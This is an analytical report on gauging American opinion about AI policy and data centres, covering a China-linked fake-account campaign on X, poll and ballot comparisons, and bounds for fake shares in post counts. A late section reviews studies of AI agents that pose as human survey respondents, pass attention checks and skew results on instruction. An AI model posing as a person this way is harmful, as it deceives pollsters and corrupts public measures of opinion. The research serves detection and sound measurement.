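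If the average post had 1,000 impressions, there were about 10 million posts about AI that year. If one in a hundred concerned data centres, that makes about 8,300 a month. In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, 43% of posts took a side, and at that rate roughly 3,600 of the 8,300 would. The impressions per post and the share about data centres are guesses, and the letter dates from well before the dispute over data centres grew. The true number for January 2026 could easily be ten times larger.

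The table assumes that 72% of genuine posts with a stance opposed data centres, as on Reddit, and that all the fakes did too. It gives the number of points that the fakes would add to the 72%:

| Genuine posts with a stance | 90 fakes (found by Linvill) | 600 fakes (200 accounts, 3 posts each) | 2,000 fakes (200 accounts, 10 posts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

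The posts that Linvill found would have made almost no difference. If all 200 accounts had posted as rarely as the ones he found, the figure would have risen from 72% to 76% at worst. The error could be large only if there were few genuine posts and the accounts posted several times as often as the ones he found. X could rule this out by publishing the posts, just as Twitter gave researchers the posts from networks it removed before the 2022 midterms.

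The dates make it even less likely that these accounts had a large effect on later counts. The surge in posts that the Soufan Center reported began in April, after X had suspended the accounts that Linvill found. The 157% growth that INK reported compares two quarters that do not include January. Opposition was also strong before these accounts posted. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025.

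But few people have reason to write #capacityauction, so an analyst who used that hashtag to measure public anger about electricity prices in January might have counted mostly posts from the fake accounts.

### What surveys found

Pollsters asked Americans about data centres many times in 2026. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, Deseret News (2026) and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, report these results:

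| Pollster | Question | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, February–March | New data centres in your area | 49% | |
| University of Pennsylvania, August | New data centres in your area | 61% | |
| Harvard/MIT, reported in June | Data centres in your area | 32% | 40% |
| Economist/YouGov, August | Good or bad for the country | 47% | 24% |
| Deseret News/Hinckley Institute, Utah | The Stratos data-centre project | 60% | 26% |
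| Bowling Green State University, Ohio, October | Temporary ban on construction | | 71% (for the ban) |

Most of these polls, including Gallup's, show more opposition than support, but the Harvard/MIT poll does not, so the choice of survey affects whether social-media volume appears to exaggerate opposition. Among people who took a side, 66% were opposed in the YouGov poll and 44% in the Harvard/MIT poll, compared with 72% of Reddit posts that took a side. If fake posts explained the whole gap between Reddit and the polls, they would have to make up 17% of those Reddit posts by YouGov's figure and half by Harvard/MIT's.

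Other explanations are much more plausible than half of Reddit being fake. Reddit's users differ from the public, and people who object to a project have more reason to post than people who don't mind it. The questions also differ, since a person can think data centres are good for the country and still not want one nearby.

The Pennsylvania surveys are the most useful for testing the claim about China because they show opposition rising by 12 points, or around 30 million adults, in about half a year. It is very hard to see how a few hundred posts in January, most or all of them with no likes, could have changed so many minds between late winter and August.

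### What voters decided

Local ballots are a stricter test than surveys because fake accounts can't vote in them. As of 13 November, voters had decided 47 measures related to data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Forty-one of the measures were on the ballot on 3 November in ten states, including 21 in Ohio.

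The 98% success rate counts measures, so a narrow win adds as much as a landslide, and the rate does not show that 98% of Americans oppose data centres. The places that vote are also self-selected. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Opponents are most likely to organise a petition where they expect to win, and residents who are content with their town's data centre have no reason to seek a referendum.

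These votes show that opposition in those places came from people who lived there. They do not show why each person voted as they did, and fake posts could have persuaded some of these residents. But Linvill and OpenAI found almost no engagement with the posts they examined, so there is little reason to think that this happened often.

### From 200 accounts to 200,000

Claims of Chinese influence began before anyone had published evidence of fake accounts. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a reprint of an NPR report, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum telling an audience in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who invested in the Stratos project in Utah, said his staff had traced internet addresses to two "cells" in the state that were working for the Chinese government.

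O'Leary alleged that China paid activists, which is a different claim from saying that it ran fake accounts. The evidence for his allegation was poor. He spoke of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but one of the supposed cells, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Both groups denied the allegation, and O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions. Deseret News reports that the nonprofits O'Leary accused later sued.

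Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that industry groups listed posts against data centres from accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admitted that they could not say precisely how many such posts came from China and its proxies. An account's foreign location is weak evidence by itself, because a Polish user who repeats a prediction by the head of an American investment company may simply be interested in it. Attributing the posts to China would require evidence about who ran the accounts.

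Two Facebook pages on the list, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", are better candidates, since both were based in Bangladesh and posed as local. "Indiana Life" had 44,000 followers. Graphika, which had been tracking the debate for a year, suspected that similar pages it saw existed only to make money. Whatever their motive, such pages should not count towards opinion in Indiana, but they are not evidence of a Chinese campaign.

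After X's announcement, the larger of its two numbers spread quickly. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News, "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000". X had looked at the whole farm and reported 200, and the newspaper gives no basis for the higher figure. If 200,000 accounts had each posted two or three times, they would have produced 400,000 to 600,000 posts, which Graphika and Clemson would probably have noticed.

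Other accounts of the case exaggerated it in less obvious ways. Axios ran the headline "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage" above an article that called organic opposition "very real". The Daily Wire said that bots were prompting states like Maine to ban new data centres. *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the case as harm to communities, though X had said only that the posts "could" manipulate the debate. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its views. An analyst who collects cases from databases or headlines would record the operation as a success, though nobody has shown that it succeeded.

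Politicians drew on the same idea. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese manipulation of public opinion, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. In August, Senator Dave McCormick wrote that China wanted Americans "afraid to build". Alabama Daily News reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville, then running for governor, had repeatedly said that China was partly responsible for the opposition. The word "partly" makes this claim hard to refute, because even one fake account would make it true.

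Some people who favour data centres rejected this line of argument. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who thinks supporters should explain the benefits of AI better, told Deseret News that it was an overstatement to say the Chinese Communist Party was driving the debate. Despite his estimate of 200,000 accounts, Stewart said that telling a community it had been "duped by China" would not work and that some of its concerns were real. DiResta compared dismissing opponents to a mistake some on the American left made about "Russian bots" after the 2016 election.

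Finding fake posts on one side of a debate feels like evidence against that side, so it is easy to dismiss the real posts too. If an analyst finds that 1% of the posts against data centres are fake, the other 99% still have to be explained. The analyst should subtract the fakes and report the remaining number, which would be nearly the same as before.

### Why remove a network with no audience

OpenAI accepted that the operation had not visibly shifted opinion. It argued that the accounts mattered because Chinese operators were "testing narratives" against American AI infrastructure. It expected the themes to remain attractive because they fit easily into real debates. An OpenAI official told Axios that this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen use its models on the subject of data centres.

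The subject is worth watching because operators can test themes so cheaply. Phone verification costs ten cents per account, or $20 for 200 accounts. At that price, an operator can try dozens of themes and put more money into whichever one attracts real people. The Bandwagon users' own work reports also described a plan to build credible, lasting accounts, so the short-lived accounts of January may not be typical of what they intended.

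The lack of engagement is also partly due to X, which Linvill thought had probably suspended the accounts before they could gather a following. If so, we can infer little from their failure about what they would have achieved with six more months. DiResta, whose rule is that effort is not impact, agrees that X was right to remove them, because a network that stays up can acquire an audience and a believable history. One can support removing the accounts without treating them as the source of public opposition.

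Both companies have a stake in how people see the issue, because OpenAI needs data centres to meet demand for its products and Elon Musk, who owns X, has an AI business that depends on them. OpenAI's finding deserves more trust than its interest would suggest, because the company published details of the operators' work and concluded that they had failed. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already". X's statement is harder to assess, because X gave a large number that suited its owner's interests and left out the facts needed to put it in proportion.

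### Campaigns from other sides

There are few other documented cases of fake accounts on AI policy. Dina Sadek of Graphika told WIRED that the company had not seen organised foreign campaigns about data centres, with two exceptions: the group of Facebook pages often run from Bangladesh, and a network of AI-made personas on several platforms that commented on many social issues and only occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Sadek said that domestic actors were leading the online conversation against data centres.

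Domestic campaigns on AI policy have mostly paid real people, like the creators who called for tighter regulation and, probably, the influencers who promoted articles favouring the AI industry. A search for fake accounts would leave their posts in the count. Industry groups such as the trade association NetChoice also campaign on AI, but under their own names.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that industry or its critics have avoided fake accounts. X decides what to disclose about its own platform. Many outside specialists have concentrated on foreign governments, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta analysed networks that platforms had removed, has closed. A domestic group running as few accounts as the 80 in the AI-bill example would probably escape notice.

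## Choose a measure of opinion on AI policy and report its uncertainty

Some towns could vote on their data centres, but Americans have had no national vote on whether to regulate AI more strictly or pause its development. Anyone who tracks opinion on those questions has to choose a substitute. They can count posts, accounts or engagement, follow a fixed panel of accounts that belong to known people, or ask people directly in a survey. In a *probability survey*, the pollster picks people at random from nearly the whole population. In an *opt-in survey*, people volunteer, usually through a website that pays them for each survey they finish.

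### Six measures compared

| Measure | What it measures | How fakes or AI can distort it | Cost to the analyst | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | How much people write for each side | Every fake post counts in full | Data access and labelling | Hours |
| One count per account | How many accounts take each side | Every fake account counts as a person | Data access and labelling | Hours |
| Engagement | How much reaction each side's posts get | Bought likes and reposts | Data access and labelling | Hours |
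| Fixed panel of known people | What those people post | Wrong matches, hijacked accounts, AI-edited posts | Weeks of matching, then little | Hours, once built |
| Probability survey | What the population answers | Some people may let AI answer for them | Tens of thousands of dollars | Two weeks to several months |
| Opt-in survey | What volunteers answer | Cheats and AI agents can sign up | A few thousand dollars | Days |

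The three counts use the same posts, so they cost the analyst about the same. At 2026 prices, a count that includes each account once is the most expensive to fake and an engagement-weighted count is the cheapest, but an operator could move any of them by ten points on the hypothetical AI bill for under $1,000.

A fixed panel of accounts is much harder to fake because the analyst chooses its members, so an operator can open 4,000 accounts without adding one to the panel. The 8,092 accounts that posted "I Voted" pictures in 2018 could have served as such a panel.

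Matching accounts to official records is not a fully reliable safeguard against fakes. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested a similar practice on 11,114 people in an opt-in survey. The pollsters asked for names and addresses, looked them up in a national voter file, and matched only 36% of the sample. In the matched group, 12% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless or dishonest answering, compared with 7% of the whole sample. Many honest respondents had declined to give their names, and some dishonest ones had given details that matched a real voter. An analyst who starts from the voter file and looks for each person's account gives no one a reason to supply a false name, but may still match a voter to an impostor's account.

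Panels also produce few opinions on narrow subjects. Twenty-four percent of X users post about politics, which would be roughly 1,900 people in a panel of 8,000. If one in a hundred of them mentioned an AI bill in a given week, the analyst would have opinions from about 19 people.

A panel also does not prevent distortion from the AI tools that real people use to write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models polish human posts on contested topics and instructed them to preserve the meaning. The models still shifted posts on most topics in a consistent direction, for example towards support for feminism. The topics did not include AI policy. The main analysis kept only rewrites that stayed on the original writer's side, so the effect would distort an average of how strongly people feel more than a count of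 posts for and against.

Probability surveys are expensive because pollsters have to find the respondents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* says Pew recruits by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses and pays an average of $11 per survey. At $11 each, the 5,119 respondents in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) cost about $56,000 before postage and staff. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, paid people $1 for an opt-in survey that took about eight minutes. At that rate, 2,000 responses would cost $2,000 plus the platform's fees.

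Polls vary just as much in speed. The advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters through web panels in two days (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people over five days in September 2026 and published the results ten days later. Pew's interviews for its AI survey took only a week in February, but it didn't publish the results until June.

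### The range to print beside a share of volume

Suppose 58% of the posts that take a side support a moratorium on building more powerful AI, and the analyst is confident that at most 15% of the posts are fake. Of every 100 posts, 85 or more are then genuine. If all 15 fakes support the moratorium, 43 of the 85 genuine posts do, or 51%. If all 15 oppose it, 58 of the 85 support it, or 68%. For an observed share *s* and a fake share of at most *f*:

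(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) ≤ genuine share ≤ *s* / (1 − *f*)

If the lower limit falls below 0 or the upper one rises above 100%, the analyst should print 0 or 100%. Otherwise the width of the range is *f* / (1 − *f*), however many posts the analyst collects. For an observed 58%:

| Largest plausible fake share | Genuine support |
|---|---|
| 2% | 57% to 59% |
| 5% | 56% to 61% |
| 10% | 53% to 64% |
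| 15% | 51% to 68% |
| 20% | 48% to 73% |
| 30% | 40% to 83% |

If the analyst has good evidence that every fake took the same side, only half the range applies. If all the fakes were in favour, genuine support lies between 51% and 58%.

The lower limit reaches 50% when *f* = 2*s* − 1, which is 16% in this example. An analyst who cannot choose a value for *f* can report this threshold instead, stating that most genuine posts support the moratorium if fewer than 16% of all posts are fake.

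The range accounts only for fake posts, and labelling errors add further uncertainty. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of tweets about ChatGPT, had three people label the same 500 tweets as positive, neutral or negative. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a classifier puts 10% of each side's posts on the wrong side, genuine support of 60% is measured as 58%. Errors at equal rates on both sides pull results towards 50%, so a real majority looks smaller.

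### How to choose the fake share

The share of accounts that a detector flags is a poor choice for *f*. Mercer applied three screens for bogus answers to the same 11,114 people. Trap questions, such as whether someone had visited the International Space Station or used an invented social network called Fizzypress, flagged 18%. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half, and matching to the voter file removed 64%. The true share of bogus answers was the same for all three screens, and Mercer notes that researchers cannot directly measure what proportion of them each method catches.

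An upper limit on *f* must allow for chance and for fakes that the checker missed. The imagined hand check judged 15% of 400 accounts fake, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the share could be as high as 18.5%. If the checker catches only 80% of fakes, dividing by 0.8 raises the limit to 23%. With *f* at 23%, the range around 58% widens to 45–75%, and the analyst can no longer say which side has the majority. This calculation assumes that the checker never mistakes a real person for a fake, which is the cautious assumption for an upper limit.

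The catch rate has to come from a test on known fakes, preferably recent ones from the same platform. It makes sense to calculate the range with both an optimistic and a pessimistic rate.

If a check finds no fakes among *n* randomly chosen accounts, the true share of fakes, *f*, could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 400 accounts that is 0.75%, or 1.5% if the check catches only half of all fakes.

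If no test gives a credible estimate of the share of fakes caught, the analyst should report the threshold and what it would cost to reach it. At a threshold of 16%, a count of 100,000 posts would need to include 16,000 fakes, which an operator could publish from 3,200 accounts for under $400. A count of 2,000 posts would need 320 fakes, which would cost under $10. These amounts are too small for cost alone to rule out a false majority.

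### What a wide range rules out

A range of 51% to 68% barely supports the claim that most genuine posts favour the moratorium. It does not support "nearly six in ten", because the share among genuine posts could be seven points lower or ten points higher. If the range includes 50%, the analyst cannot say which side leads.

Claims about change need even more care. Suppose the observed share rose from 52% last month to 58% now, with *f* at 15% in both months. Genuine support was then between 44% and 61% last month and is between 51% and 68% now, so it could have fallen. The rise would be good evidence of growing support only if the fake share and the side it took stayed the same, and an operator can change both in a day.

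Even a narrow range describes people who post. "Most Americans support a moratorium" needs a survey, whatever *f* is.

### What surveys found about regulation and risk

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll, which used a probability panel. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers survival, safety standards and pace, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) covers regulation. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same general question since 2021.

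| Source | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, US adults | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
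| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Navigator Research | Published 21 October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |

Navigator Research found that support for AI regulation had grown by six points since December 2025, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. In an October survey reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

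Measured support for a moratorium depends heavily on wording. Quinnipiac found that 30% of respondents wanted to stop AI development, but 77% wanted to either stop or slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Labeling posts that say "slow this down" as support for a moratorium could therefore more than double the measured support.

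Poll results also depend on who is surveyed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with that sentence in July 2023, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The surveys were up to a year and a half apart, so timing may explain part of the gap.

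A question's form can also favour one answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how far people "agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. In an opt-in sample, careless respondents tend to agree with anything. If 7% of a sample agreed regardless and 60% of the others agreed sincerely, measured agreement would be almost 3 points too high. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is harder to agree with casually because it mentions a cost.

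Few studies directly compare posts with surveys on AI regulation. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that online hostility to AI comes from a "loud minority", citing a finding that 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. It is right that heavy posters are unusual people, but Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected the reverse. Worried people were therefore a majority in the United States in 2026, even though most of them never post about it. On data centres, Reddit posts and most surveys both showed more opposition than support.

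Probability surveys have their own weaknesses. After refusals and dropouts, only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered its February survey. Weighting adjusts for age, education and similar traits, but not for an interest in politics that no question measured. It also reduces precision. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in the summer and reported a margin of error of 3.48 points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. After weighting, the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

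### AI agents that answer surveys

Opt-in surveys face the same threat as post counts. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and party. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless respondents. When told to favour the Republicans, it chose their 2028 candidate in 97% of trials, compared with 38% without the instruction. It still reported its assigned party affiliation.

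Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 people. The formula for fake posts gives a similar number, since moving a candidate from 49% to 50% in a poll of 1,600 takes 32 fake answers. It takes far fewer fakes to shift a survey than a post count because survey samples are so small.

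Getting an AI agent's answers into a survey sample is much harder than posting on X. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's agent completed surveys that a researcher had handed to it. Nobody showed that it could join a survey company's panel, build up a history there and receive invitations unnoticed. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. Their distinction between completing a survey and getting into a panel is a good one, though one of them works for Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

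Zhang and colleagues measured how many respondents already behave like AI agents. They chose five tests that people rarely fail and ran them on seven platforms. They also tested 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed:

| Platform | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
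| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 people, so it is hard to rank the platforms in the middle of the table. Correcting for the 2.4% gives an agent share of about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk, assuming that the tests catch every agent. If an opt-in survey found 58% support, support among its human respondents could then be anywhere from 56% to 60% on Prolific and from 30% to 97% on MTurk. The 4% may be too high, since people at home do things that look automated, such as pasting text from elsewhere. But the tests caught only two-thirds of the surveys that one AI agent completed with human help, and at that catch rate Prolific's share would be nearly 6%.

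One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, escaped detection every time. This did not worry Zhang and colleagues, because the agent took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. That would deter someone who cheats for money, but not an operator who wants to change a poll, because 52 answers would cost $324. The better reason for confidence is that the platforms with low failure rates also make it difficult to enrol many fake people.

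Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, which Prolific funded. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and had not let outsiders test its detector. The study also used respondents with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to ordinary samples. The researchers thought the flagged answers came from older, cruder bots, because AI chatbots gave better answers than people did.

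People remain a large part of the problem in online surveys. The researcher Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced many apparent bots to people abroad who were taking surveys for money. Other participants let AI help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but written answers are clearly more exposed to AI use than multiple-choice ones.

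Errors in opt-in polls have already reached the news. Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) reports that the polling company YouGov fully retracted a finding about churchgoing among young adults. Pew Research Center warns that opt-in polls are least reliable for young adults and rare behaviour, but says they can match probability polls on a simple question put to all adults. "Should the government regulate AI more?" is such a question, so a well-screened opt-in survey is a reasonable second choice.

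The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows members to report precision, such as a margin of error, for opt-in samples only if they describe the model behind it. Demand Progress reported a margin of error of 2.4% for its web-panel poll. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) also reported a margin of error, and it weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks, a kind of test that Westwood's agent nearly always passed.

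For now, fake respondents can hardly enter probability surveys in large numbers. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, and its members take fewer than two surveys a month. A member could still let AI answer, but this would affect only that member's responses. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has similar protection because it dials random phone numbers and uses live interviewers. An analyst who needs to know how many people support regulation should use a probability survey and repeat the same question, even if the budget allows only two surveys a year.

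### What volume is still good for

Between surveys, volume can show that people have started discussing something new. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* found that the mix of subjects changed more clearly over time than the balance of positive and negative posts. It found no evidence of a steady shift in stance after allowing for how the posts were collected. A rise in one subject is therefore a reason to add a question about it to the next survey. The analyst should first read some of the posts, since a few dozen fake accounts could produce most of the posts under a rare hashtag.

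Social-media volume can also show the day or hour a reaction began, which a survey can do only by interviewing constantly. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated system that has surveyed 11 Prolific users a day about AI since April 2024. Even if those 11 were a random sample, a single day's result would have a margin of error of about 30 points, and a month's would have one of about 5. The survey can still show, weeks later, whether opinion moved, and often it has not. After the warnings about AI agents in September 2026, Quinnipiac's figures on AI's harm and good in daily life were little different from those in March.

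Posts are also an easy source of arguments to test in a survey. The Reddit study of data centres found that water and power scarcity was the most common complaint, and a pollster could ask a random sample how much they worry about each. Fake accounts can supply arguments too, but the survey will show whether real people hold them.

### What a published figure should disclose

AAPOR's code covers studies of social-media posts as well as surveys. It requires researchers to name the sponsor, the source and dates of the posts and the rules for including them, and to report any screening for bots and any use of AI. If they took no steps to check quality, they have to say so. A share of volume on AI policy should come with:

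- the sponsor, platform, language, dates and search terms
- the unit (posts, accounts or engagement) and how many took no side
- who or what labelled the posts, with which instructions, and how often two labellers agreed
- how many accounts the analyst removed as fake, by what rule, and the result before and after
- the largest plausible fake share, the evidence for it and the range it implies
- the closest survey result, with its date, sample and exact question

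A short notice can include the most important of these details: "From 1 to 7 March, 40,000 accounts on X posted in English for or against a moratorium, and 58% supported it. If up to 15% of the accounts are fake, between 51% and 68% of the genuine accounts supported it. These accounts do not represent the public. In a national poll published on 30 September 2026, 30% of US adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated."
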